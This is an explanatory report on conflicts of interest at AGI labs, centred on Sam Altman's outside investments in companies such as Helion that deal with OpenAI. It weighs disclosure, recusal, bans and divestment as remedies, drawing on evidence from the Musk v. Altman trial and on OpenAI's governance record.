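# Should the heads of AGI labs be barred from investing in companies that deal with their lab?

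## Altman's outside investments and the remedies proposed

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, is an AGI lab. AGI labs are companies whose stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, and it added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 that subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which has to advance a stated mission as well as earn money. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares after the restructuring but appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation's board consists of Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and seven people whom OpenAI describes as independent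 directors. An independent director is a board member with no personal or business tie that could sway the decision at hand.

Most of Altman's wealth is outside OpenAI. He has no direct equity in the company, only a "tiny sliver" of exposure through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup incubator he once ran, as Dina reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026). Forbes put his fortune at about $4 billion in May 2026. It comes from stakes in startups, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), some bought before he joined OpenAI and some while he was there. Many date back to his Y Combinator years and the contacts he made then.

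Several of these startups now sell to OpenAI, license data to it or work with it. That puts Altman in a conflict of interest, a situation in which a person who makes decisions for an organisation could gain personally from them. The conflict exists whether or not he has steered a contract to any of the startups. Lawyers call such contracts related-party deals, meaning transactions between an organisation and a person or company tied to one of its leaders, directors or large owners.

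Companies usually handle such deals by recusal, in which the leader takes no part in the decision but keeps the stake. In divestment, the leader sells or gives up the stake, which ends the conflict. A ban is a standing rule that a lab's leaders may not hold stakes in companies that deal with the lab, so nobody has to decide who should be recused from each deal.

### The holdings shown in court

The best public evidence of the overlap is a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI, showed the list to a federal court in Oakland, California, on 12 May 2026. The holdings' listed fair market value on 31 December 2025 totaled over $2 billion.

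| Company | Business | Altman's stake at 31 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion Energy | Fusion power | About $1.7 billion |
| Stripe | Financial software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | Already sold; worth over $600 million when the company listed in 2024 |

Reuters names four more companies without giving values: Lattice (staff-management software), Humane (AI devices), Software Applications (AI software) and Formation Bio (AI drug development).

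The four published values add up to about $2.6 billion. Roughly two thirds of that is Helion, a fusion company with no revenue, so by value the argument about Altman's conflicts is largely about one company. The total is uncertain because Helion's valuation depends on what private investors last agreed to pay. The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, retold *Wall Street Journal* reporting from June 2026 that a new funding round had valued Helion at $15.5 billion and Altman's share of it at $4.1 billion or more. The article is openly hostile to Altman, but if those figures are right, his Helion stake more than doubled in value in six months.

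The size of a stake is also a poor guide to how much a deal with OpenAI could be worth to its owner. Stripe handles payments for many businesses, so one more large customer probably adds little to its valuation. Helion is still trying to build its first power plant, and a promise from OpenAI to buy electricity could matter a lot to its next investor. Reuters gives Helion's private valuation as $5.4 billion. If that figure and the court's are on the same basis, Altman owned about 31% of the company, and a contract that raised its value by $1 billion would have made him about $310 million richer on paper.

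If OpenAI overpaid for the electricity, Altman would lose almost nothing, because he owns almost none of OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lose money on a bad deal because he has a stake in the company of about $30 billion. Altman's lack of equity removes one of the ordinary checks on a chief executive who also owns part of a supplier, even though it sounds like the cleaner arrangement.

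OpenAI's computing deal with the chip maker Cerebras is worth $10 billion, but Altman's stake in the company was the smallest of the four. Even after the sixfold rise that 新智元 reports for the first half of 2026, the stake would be worth about $20 million. Cerebras would therefore rank near the top of these conflicts by contract size but near the bottom by how much Altman stood to gain.

### No ruling on self-dealing

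The list became public through *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit with broader claims. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years and later fell out with the other founders. In August 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of breach of charitable trust (using a charity's assets against the purpose for which donors gave them) and unjust enrichment. He sought $150 billion in damages, payable to OpenAI's charitable arm, and Altman's removal. Altman's side investments came in as evidence that he had used his position for his own benefit.

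After a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026. Musk had three years to bring the charitable-trust claim. OpenAI's lawyers argued that this period had begun long before, since Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dates from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft led OpenAI to drop its limits on investors' profits.

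The jurors never got past that first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, still called the outcome "substantive" because, he said, Musk had held back the claims to use them against a competitor. That may be a fair comment on Musk's motives, but it has no bearing on whether Altman profited improperly, which no court has ruled on. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports.

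A verdict on the merits might not have settled the matter either, because the jury would have had to decide whether the founders betrayed a charity's purpose, and a chief executive can own part of a supplier without doing that. The more direct inquiries are political. On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman for OpenAI's past and present conflict-of-interest policies. Its chairman, James Comer, wrote that the committee wanted to know whether nonprofit money was raising the value of companies in which executives hold an interest, and that the results would inform possible legislation. Four days later ten state attorneys general, all Republicans, urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the US stock market, to examine OpenAI's documents before the company sells shares to the public. Neither request is a finding against Altman.

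### The case for a higher standard

Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, raised the complaint before the trial. In June 2025 they published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a website that collects documented concerns about OpenAI in four areas: its restructuring, the integrity of its chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, spent about a year collecting the material. The site fills more than 50 pages and draws on corporate disclosures, legal complaints, open letters and press reports, according to The Verge's *The ‘OpenAI Files’ will help you understand how Sam Altman’s company works* (2025). The publishers count over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees.

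Most of this was already public, so the collection is only as reliable as the reporting it draws on. The watchdogs could offer only a "best guess" at Altman's investments. The Verge identified six companies on their list that had overlapping business with OpenAI, which included partnerships, supply relationships and possible acquisitions. Four of the six (Helion, Stripe, Retro and Reddit) appeared in the court document eleven months later. The other two, Rewind AI and Rain AI, are not among the companies Reuters named from it.

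The watchdogs' argument starts from OpenAI's own account of its work. They argue that a company trying to build machines able to do most human jobs makes decisions that affect nearly everyone, including people who never bought its products or shares, so its leaders should meet a much higher standard of conduct than those of an ordinary firm. In The Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Johnston adds the legal argument that OpenAI's nonprofit structure creates a fiduciary duty to humanity, a legal obligation to put the public's interest first. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, goes further in the same release and accuses Altman of self-dealing.

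Neither the watchdogs' published proposals nor a trade site's summary of them mentions a ban. In the "Vision for Change" on the site's home page, the watchdogs ask that leaders be "carefully vetted for integrity and conflicts of interest", but not that anyone sell a holding or refrain from buying one. The press release lists other reforms: keeping the caps on investors' profits, putting the mission first and setting up robust oversight. The trade site's summary, AI News' *‘OpenAI Files’ Push for Accountability in the Race to AGI*, which was written with help from ChatGPT, lists clear disclosure of leaders' conflicts among the recommendations.

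High stakes are a reason for strict rules, but not necessarily for a ban. Someone could fully accept the watchdogs' premise and conclude that OpenAI needs better vetting and a tougher board. The argument for a ban also requires that vetting and recusal fail in practice, or that nobody outside the company can tell whether they have worked.

The AI News article also raises an objection to the focus on a single company. If the standard follows from what AGI could do, it applies equally to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. This seems right, and it favours a general rule for lab leaders over one written with Altman in mind.

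### What OpenAI has promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that its main fiduciary duty was to humanity, and promised to work diligently to "minimize conflicts of interest" among its staff and stakeholders that could undermine its aim of spreading AGI's benefits widely. This promise covers Altman as an employee, but it doesn't require OpenAI to eliminate such conflicts, and it applies only to those that might compromise that aim. A defender of the Helion contract could argue that cheap fusion power serves it.

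*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) sets out five principles for OpenAI: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the 2018 charter's promise about conflicts of interest, and the text never uses the phrase. The closest it comes is a general remark that OpenAI deserves "an enormous amount of scrutiny". index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* (2026), which compares the two documents, quotes the old clause as an example of the firmer commitments OpenAI used to make. OpenAI did not formally withdraw the charter, which stayed on its website after the new principles came out. It is unclear whether the clause still binds anyone, though OpenAI could easily clarify this.

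OpenAI maintains that ordinary corporate safeguards are enough: Altman discloses an interest and stays out of the decision, and the board approves the terms. Altman testified that he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed an agreement in 2024, and he described his part in a content deal with Reddit as a "standard corporate recusal". According to press reports cited by the House Oversight Committee, the board also has an audit committee that reviews conflicts of interest involving directors and officers. OpenAI has not published details of how the audit committee works.

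### The remedies, from mildest to most severe

Disclosure is the least demanding remedy. Altman would tell the board or the public what he owns, but he would keep his shares and his say over the deals. Every stricter remedy depends on disclosure, since directors cannot keep a chief executive out of a decision if they don't know he has a stake in it. The directors who briefly fired Altman in 2023 reportedly knew little about his investments.

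The next remedy is recusal with independent approval, which OpenAI says it already practises. The leader stays out of the decision, and directors with no interest of their own judge whether the deal is good for the lab. Recusal alone is not enough, because if people who report to Altman make the decision, they could be swayed by knowing what he owns. The directors must also be free of conflicts, and the watchdogs alleged in 2025 that several members of OpenAI's board had potential conflicts too. Even when both safeguards work, the leader still gains if the deal goes through.

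A ban on new stakes would stop leaders from buying into companies that deal with the lab but let them keep the stakes they already have. It would be easy to obey, but it may come too late for Altman. He first invested in Helion in 2015 and put in another $375 million in 2021, when he was already running OpenAI. He didn't ask OpenAI's board to look into working with Helion until late 2022, so a rule limited to companies that already did business with OpenAI would have allowed the 2021 investment. To prohibit it, the rule would have had to cover likely future suppliers, and an AI lab has many of those because it needs power, chips, data and software.

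Forced divestment, the most severe remedy, would require leaders to sell or give up existing stakes in any company that deals with the lab. A full ban combines this with the bar on new purchases. For Altman, divestment would have meant parting with about $2.6 billion of shares at December 2025 values, most of them in private companies with no ready market. A blind trust is milder, since a trustee manages the assets without telling the owner what the trust holds. But Altman would know that the trust started with a large stake in Helion, and would have reason to think it still held that stake until the trustee sold it. The lab can also end the conflict by declining to do business with the company.

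## Finding out what lab leaders own

Altman estimates that he and his venture funds have invested in more than 400 companies. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation from June 2024, valued the holdings he controlled at at least $2.8 billion and described much of the portfolio as not widely known. The list shown in court covers nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. Any of the others could do so later, so OpenAI has to check every prospective supplier, partner and acquisition against the whole portfolio, which requires someone other than Altman to have an up-to-date list of his investments.

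### What to disclose, to whom and when

A list of shares in the leader's own name would miss a lot. Altman invests partly through Hydrazine, his family office (a private firm that manages one family's money). In summer 2025 he approached Stoke Space, a rocket maker, and proposed that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), Altman's husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, and the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the link in April 2026. Leaders therefore need to disclose the holdings of their families and of any fund or firm they control.

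Lab leaders should disclose debts too. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral for a credit line from JPMorgan, which he uses to invest in more startups. A lender can usually demand more collateral when pledged shares fall in value, so a borrower has reason to care about a startup's next valuation even if he never plans to sell. Board seats also matter, because a director owes loyalty to the company he serves. Altman holds no equity in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup that OpenAI backs, but he is one of its directors.

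The full list should go to the independent directors, or to a compliance officer who reports to them and not to the chief executive. Sharing it more widely inside the lab could sway the staff who negotiate the deals. Investors and the public need the full list less than they need details of the related-party deals: who the parties were, how much money was involved and how large the leader's stake was.

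Companies commonly collect these disclosures once a year. That is too infrequent for an active investor, who could buy a stake in January and discuss a deal with the same company in March. A leader should also report a holding before the lab's first conversation with the company, because the leader may already have picked the supplier by the time a contract reaches the board.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

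A venture fund is normally a limited partnership. Outside investors, called limited partners, put up most of the money. A general partner runs the fund, chooses the startups and usually takes a fee and a share of the profits. When OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in 2021, Altman was the general partner, so he, not OpenAI, legally owned and controlled it. OpenAI marketed the fund much like a corporate venture arm, but Altman raised the money from outside and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Microsoft and other partners of OpenAI supplied the fund's $175 million, and OpenAI itself invested nothing, NDTV reported. By 2023 the fund's assets were worth $325 million, according to Critical Playground.

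None of this was illegal. OpenAI told the news site Axios that it had put the fund in Altman's name because that was the easiest way to get started quickly. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until shortly after the 2023 firing, complained that Altman never told the board he owned the fund. She said he constantly presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.

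OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Quartz that the arrangement was temporary and "involved no personal investment or financial interest from Sam". This is compatible with Toner's account, because Altman could have owned the fund, taken nothing from it and still not told the board. OpenAI's response to the podcast didn't settle the matter either. *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the company said it was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, and that it cited an outside review of the firing that had found no concern about finances or statements to investors.

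The seriousness of the omission depends on what counts as an interest. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that checks her claims one by one, points out that everyone knew Altman was an active investor with many indirect interests, and takes Toner to mean direct interests. The AI critic Gary Marcus judges Altman more harshly in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*, accusing him of lying by omission when he told a Senate hearing under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI, since he owned the fund and had an indirect stake through Y Combinator.

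If OpenAI is right that Altman had no share in the OpenAI Startup Fund's profits, the fund gave him no direct financial motive. But it did give him control over which startups received money from OpenAI's partners, and he had personal stakes in hundreds of startups. The arrangement was also a risk for OpenAI, because Altman still legally owned the fund, which carried the company's name, after the board fired him in November 2023. A disclosure rule for lab leaders should cover what they control as well as what they profit from.

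The Axios journalist Dan Primack raised the issue in February 2024. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing on 29 March recorded that control of the fund had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021. The arrangement had lasted about three years but ended within two months of the first press report, which suggests that it had never been hard to fix.

### Rain AI

Rain AI, a startup founded in 2017, wanted to make chips that ran AI computations close to memory, which would save time and power by moving less data to and from the processor. Altman invested in its seed round in 2018, putting in more than $1 million in all, according to a *Wired* report cited by Data Center Dynamics. In 2019, while Altman was chief executive, OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available.

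The Information confirms the sum and describes the letter as nonbinding. A purchase depended on a successful pilot of the chips, and OpenAI never bought any. Rain later failed to find a buyer and nearly shut down, and almost all its employees left. OpenAI considered acquiring Rain but took only some of its patents. The Information treats the episode as evidence that an investment by Altman doesn't guarantee much help from OpenAI.

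That is fair about the outcome, and there is no sign that Altman made money on Rain. But in 2019 nobody knew the chips would fail. A startup with no product can show investors a $51 million letter from a well-known customer, which may help it raise money even if the letter isn't binding. The public learned of the letter in December 2023, four years after OpenAI signed it, and only because *Wired* found out. The later patent purchase was a second related-party deal with Rain.

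### The 2023 firing and the unpublished policy

When the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid". Some of the directors who voted to remove him felt that, without proper disclosures, they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was pursuing for OpenAI, according to Business Today's account of the *Journal*'s reporting.

The Startup Fund was probably a contributing cause of Altman's firing and not the main one. Toner said Altman had withheld information for years, until four directors could no longer believe what he told them. Her examples included the launch of ChatGPT, which the board learned about on Twitter, and inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. Only the Startup Fund example concerned his finances. The law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate, interviewed dozens of people and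 reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm also attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but without a full inquiry, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary does not mention his investments.

With the summary, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy. The board also set up the audit committee that reviews such conflicts. OpenAI didn't publish the policy, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers a spouse's investments, how large a stake must be to count, or what happens to an executive who fails to report one.

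OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, the annual Form 990 that American charities must make public, gives a few details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Directors and officers must disclose potential conflicts, and once a year they fill in a disclosure form and confirm that they are following the policy. The audit committee, made up entirely of independent directors, oversees this. On whether the public can see the policy, OpenAI wrote that it makes no documents available "except as required by law".

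Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, thinks the system works. He testified in court on 11 May 2026 that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*). Taylor is well placed to know, but he is also defending a process that his own board designed. Publishing the policy would let other people judge the process.

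### Are the reviewers independent?

A complete list of Altman's holdings is of limited use if the people who receive it have conflicts of their own. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Microsoft while Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. In 2022 he also co-founded Inflection AI, which built a rival chatbot. Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid potential conflicts because his venture firm, Greylock, was investing in companies that used OpenAI's technology. He was reportedly unhappy in private about leaving, but his departure ended the conflict on OpenAI's side, which recusal would not have done.

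Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director, runs Quora, whose app Poe gives users access to chatbots from several labs, including OpenAI. That makes Quora a customer of OpenAI and, to some extent, a competitor for the same users. Of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. On its 2024 tax return, OpenAI counts eight of its nine directors as independent. Altman, as chief executive, must be the exception, so OpenAI classes D'Angelo as independent. The tax authorities' test for independence is mainly about pay and large transactions, and a director can pass it while running a business that depends on the lab's products.

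The classification can also change quickly. Fidji Simo, then head of the grocery delivery company Instacart, joined the board in March 2024 and was another of the eight. In August 2025 she became a senior executive at OpenAI. The move was not improper, but a director who may want a job from the chief executive has a reason not to antagonise him.

When Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI announced that its new board would include a non-voting observer for Microsoft. Observers normally hear the board's discussions and see its papers, which is valuable to a company that invests in OpenAI, sells it computing power and competes with it. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining the partnership, and said the new board had made enough progress for it to leave.

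Greg Brockman's case is the most awkward for a recusal policy. As OpenAI's president, he is an obvious person to take over a decision if Altman recuses himself. At the trial, Brockman disclosed that he had a stake in Helion and that he owned shares in Cerebras during periods when OpenAI was discussing buying the chip maker, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Has $30 Billion Stake, Deep Ties to Altman*. Altman had also given Brockman a percentage of Altman's family office. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, learned this from Altman and told Musk in an email that it was compensation "on the side" that might increase Brockman's allegiance to Altman. When asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman answered, "I don't know I would say it quite like that," according to The American Bazaar.

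Brockman has a large stake in OpenAI to protect, but a share in Altman's family office could give him a smaller version of Altman's conflicts, including in companies where he hasn't invested himself. If he reviews a deal from which Altman is recused, the board should treat him as an interested party too.

### What the tax return leaves out

OpenAI answered "no" throughout the Form 990 section on dealings with insiders for 2024, the year it signed its agreement with Helion. The answers can still be accurate, because they cover only the nonprofit, which had one employee and spent $7.8 million that year. OpenAI's commercial contracts belong to its for-profit companies.

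Even a deal by the nonprofit itself might not have counted. The form covers a company that insiders own only if they hold 35% or more of it between them. Altman's stake in Helion, at roughly 31%, would fall just short on its own. OpenAI also answered "no" when asked whether any officer, director or key employee had a business relationship with another. The return lists Brockman only as a former director and president of the nonprofit, which may be why his share of Altman's family office didn't affect the answer. The return is good evidence that a conflict policy exists, but it doesn't show whether anyone follows it.

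### The demands of May 2026

The House Oversight Committee's letter requested the missing conflict policies, everything since 2015 that concerns the audit committee, and a briefing from the chief legal officer, the general counsel or whoever else oversees the audit committee. The letter set a deadline of 22 May. It is not a subpoena, and it does not ask Altman to testify, although some reports said the committee had called him. Wieder's *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* reports that OpenAI gave no immediate comment, and the company does not appear to have replied in public since.

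Ten state attorneys general want OpenAI's conflicts of interest and its transactions with executives on the public record before state pension funds buy its shares, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports. Montana's Austin Knudsen led their letter to the SEC, joined by Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They argue that the pension funds would be "forced buyers" because many track stock indexes that a company of OpenAI's size would quickly join. No public answer from the SEC has emerged.

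These Republican-led requests are reasonable. A company that already has a written policy and annual disclosure forms could hand them over with little effort. The requests are also partly political. Comer, the House committee's chairman, supported Musk's government cost-cutting project in 2025, and Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin note that Musk's critics accuse him and other OpenAI rivals of trying to turn regulators against the company.

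### What a share sale would reveal

A company that sells shares to the American public must file a registration statement, the S-1, and the SEC's rules on related-party deals are much stricter than the tax form's. In an S-1, OpenAI would have to describe every transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, an owner of more than 5% or a close relative of theirs had a material interest. It would have to give the value of the deal and of that person's interest, explain how it reviews such deals, and identify any it didn't review. For each director it calls independent, it would also have to describe the kinds of business ties the board considered when making that decision. These should include D'Angelo's ties to Quora if he is still a director.

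OpenAI has already filed a draft confidentially. It announced the filing on 8 June 2026 and said it had not decided when to list (Associated Press, *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’*, 2026). SEC staff can question the draft and ask for changes, so the attorneys general may already be having an effect that outsiders can't see. OpenAI must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). If he later decides against listing at all, OpenAI may never have to publish the draft.

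The S-1 would also have gaps. It covers roughly the last three financial years, so a filing in 2027 should include the Helion agreement of 2024 but not the Rain letter of 2019. The rules generally don't treat an interest as material if the company's insiders together own less than 10% of the other business and have no role there beyond a board seat. Helion is well above that line. Stripe is probably far below it, since Altman's $633 million would be about 1% of the company at the $65 billion valuation that Quartz gave in 2024. The Cerebras contract would probably be left out too, despite its size, because his stake there was far smaller. Since the rules apply to transactions, OpenAI would not have to list the hundreds of holdings in companies that have not done business with it.

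## How recusal and board approval have worked in practice

Even when a board knows everything its chief executive owns, it still has to keep that person out of deals involving those holdings. A chief executive can step out of one stage of a deal and still take part in all the others. Someone proposes the deal, vouches for it and negotiates the terms, and directors or executives then approve it. Someone also has to oversee it afterwards, which can mean extending deadlines or deciding whether to buy more.

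Musk's lawyer asked Altman in court what recusal had meant in his dealings with Helion. According to GeekWire, Altman answered that it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms". Under that definition, he was free to propose a deal, recommend it and manage it once OpenAI had signed. The table shows what is publicly known about his part in three cases.

| Stage | Helion power agreement, 2024 | Proposed investment in Helion | Reddit data deal, 2024 |
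|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Asked the board to explore working with Helion | Proposed that OpenAI put in about $500 million | Deal grew out of a legal dispute |
| Vouching | Told the board it was a good deal | Pushed for it | Not known |
| Negotiating | Says he stayed out "on both sides" | OpenAI declined | Took part, at the board's request |
| Approving | Did not vote or sign | Stayed out of the formal decision | Board approved the final terms |
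| Overseeing | Not known | Nothing to oversee | Not known |

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI can defend all of this while admitting that Altman spoke up. Chief executives are supposed to bring ideas to the board, and one who has chaired a fusion company for years knows more about fusion than most directors do. On this view, OpenAI is protected because other people judge the idea and know about his stake when they do. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), Altman testified that he recuses himself from related-party deals and lets the boards of the companies involved decide. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, backed him up, stressing in court that Altman had stayed out of the Helion discussions, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*.

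The best support for this account comes from Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI director from 2020 to 2023 who has worked for three of Musk's companies and has four children with him. According to Local News Matters (2026), she testified that Altman and Brockman had disclosed their interests in Helion to the board and had not voted on the proposed energy deal. She still disliked the deal, calling it "super out of left field" and a "major bet on a speculative technology". Her ties to Musk give her little reason to help Altman, which makes her testimony about the disclosure more convincing, though they are also a reason to discount her criticism of the deal. The directors who complained in 2023 that they knew little about Altman's investments may have known about Helion but not much else.

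The terms of the 2024 agreement also look cautious. Altman described it as giving OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, and OpenAI has never bought any. Microsoft had already signed a contract with Helion for 50 megawatts in 2023, and the steelmaker Nucor is developing a 500-megawatt plant with Helion. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner by then, so its contract isn't fully independent evidence of Helion's merits, but Nucor has no obvious reason to do Altman a favour.

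The value of board approval depends on who sits on the board, and Altman had a say in choosing OpenAI's. Musk's lawyer showed the court texts from the weekend after the 2023 firing, in which Altman, Taylor and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, discussed who should sit on a new board. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Taylor was one of the names. One of Altman's conditions for returning was a stable new board that "would work with me", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Any chief executive would want a board he could work with, and Altman replied, correctly, that the directors who had fired him appointed the new members. But the board's approval is still weaker protection than a vote by directors he had no hand in picking.

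### Helion before the vote

Altman chaired Helion from 2015 until March 2026. A month before he left, Helion's chief executive, David Kirtley, described him as an active chairman who focused on the long-term vision and asked "How do we move faster?" (Fortune, 2026). Altman testified that over the same period he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power.

Recusal from a Helion contract doesn't cover the other decisions at OpenAI that affect what Helion is worth, such as how much to rely on fusion rather than gas, solar or ordinary nuclear power, and whether to talk to Helion's competitors. A chief executive could hardly recuse himself from energy strategy at a company that needs as much electricity as OpenAI does, so the conflict persists even if he never sees a Helion contract.

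The proposed investment in Helion is the hardest case for OpenAI's defence. Helion was behind on its promised demonstration of energy generation and running low on cash, according to Business Today, which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. It hoped to raise $1 billion, and Altman proposed that OpenAI supply about half, at a valuation of about $35 billion. That was more than six times Helion's valuation in its previous round.

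Altman kept out of the formal decision, but OpenAI's employees knew that the Helion investment was his idea. Those who reviewed the proposal doubted that Helion's technology would work. Some avoided the Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their messages might end up in court, a detail that the House Oversight Committee repeated in its letter to Altman. This is a problem for board approval because directors, who are not fusion engineers, rely on staff to tell them what is wrong with a deal. If staff are afraid to put their doubts in writing, independent directors can vote in good faith without knowing the deal's worst problems. There is no evidence that this happened here, since OpenAI turned the investment down, but keeping Altman out of the vote would not have prevented it.

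While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman also asked it to back Helion. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the resulting deal himself, which surprised some of his staff. Helion (2025) lists SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 among the new investors in its January 2025 round, which may be this deal. OpenAI was not a party to the deal, so a policy that covers only OpenAI's own transactions would not have applied. But SoftBank was about to invest in OpenAI, so it had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Altman, and he had that leverage only because he ran OpenAI.

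### What the price was worth to Altman

The early stages matter because of the sums involved. At the end of 2025, Altman's stake of about 31% in Helion was worth about $1.65 billion, based on a valuation of $5.4 billion. At a valuation of $35 billion, the same stake would have been worth about $10.7 billion, before a reduction of less than 3% from $1 billion of new shares. On paper, Altman would have gained about $9 billion.

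If OpenAI had simply given Helion $500 million in cash, Altman's 31% share would have come to about $150 million. The valuation was worth roughly 60 times as much to him.

For OpenAI, by contrast, a higher valuation was worse. Its $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion at $35 billion, compared with about 8% at the old valuation. So the price is the term that a conflicted leader should be kept furthest from. It is unclear who came up with the $35 billion figure, but it was attached to a proposal that Altman made.

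Sam Altman could not readily turn a paper gain on Helion into cash, because nobody could quickly sell a third of a private fusion company. The gain would still be useful to him as collateral if his Helion shares are among those he has pledged for his credit line.

### The refusal and what came after it

OpenAI declined to invest and instead made a separate agreement that gave it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Altman left Helion's board on 23 March 2026, saying he could no longer hold both roles while the companies explored working together "at significant scale". He kept his stake and promised to stay out of any deal negotiations, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman exits Helion Energy's board as firms explore partnership* (Lamba, 2026). This promise was broader than the recusal he later described in court, which began only at the decision to proceed. He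 seems to have kept it, at least judging by his testimony in May that he knew of a second agreement from March but not its details.

The quantities are very large for a company that has never sold electricity. The framework under discussion in March would have given OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output at first, with 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 by 2035. Helion expects each reactor to produce about 50 megawatts, so the 2030 target would take roughly 100 reactors (The Next Web, *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*, 2026), and the 2035 target about 1,000. Helion's contracts with Microsoft and Nucor total 0.55 gigawatts.

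The refusal could be read as the safeguard working. The chief executive wanted OpenAI to buy shares in Helion, which would have added billions to his fortune. His own staff thought it was a bad idea, and OpenAI declined. It then took an option to buy electricity from Helion in the future, which commits it to much less than buying shares would have. If Helion fails, OpenAI will not have lost $500 million on shares.

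The less flattering reading is that Altman's proposal had already done much to help Helion. It brought a struggling supplier to OpenAI's attention, and OpenAI still gave Helion a contract when the investment fell through. Helion then cited that contract in conversations with prospective investors. In June it raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion (Helion, 2026). Thrive Capital, a major OpenAI investor with close ties to Altman, led the round. If Altman still had the same shares, they were now worth about $4.6 billion, which is about $3 billion more than before but $6 billion less than at the price he had proposed OpenAI pay.

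Nobody outside Helion's funding round can say how much of that $3 billion OpenAI's contract created. Helion had also reached a record plasma temperature of 150 million degrees Celsius in February, and investors were keen on companies that might power data centres. Still, Helion mentioned the contract to investors, presumably because it thought they would care.

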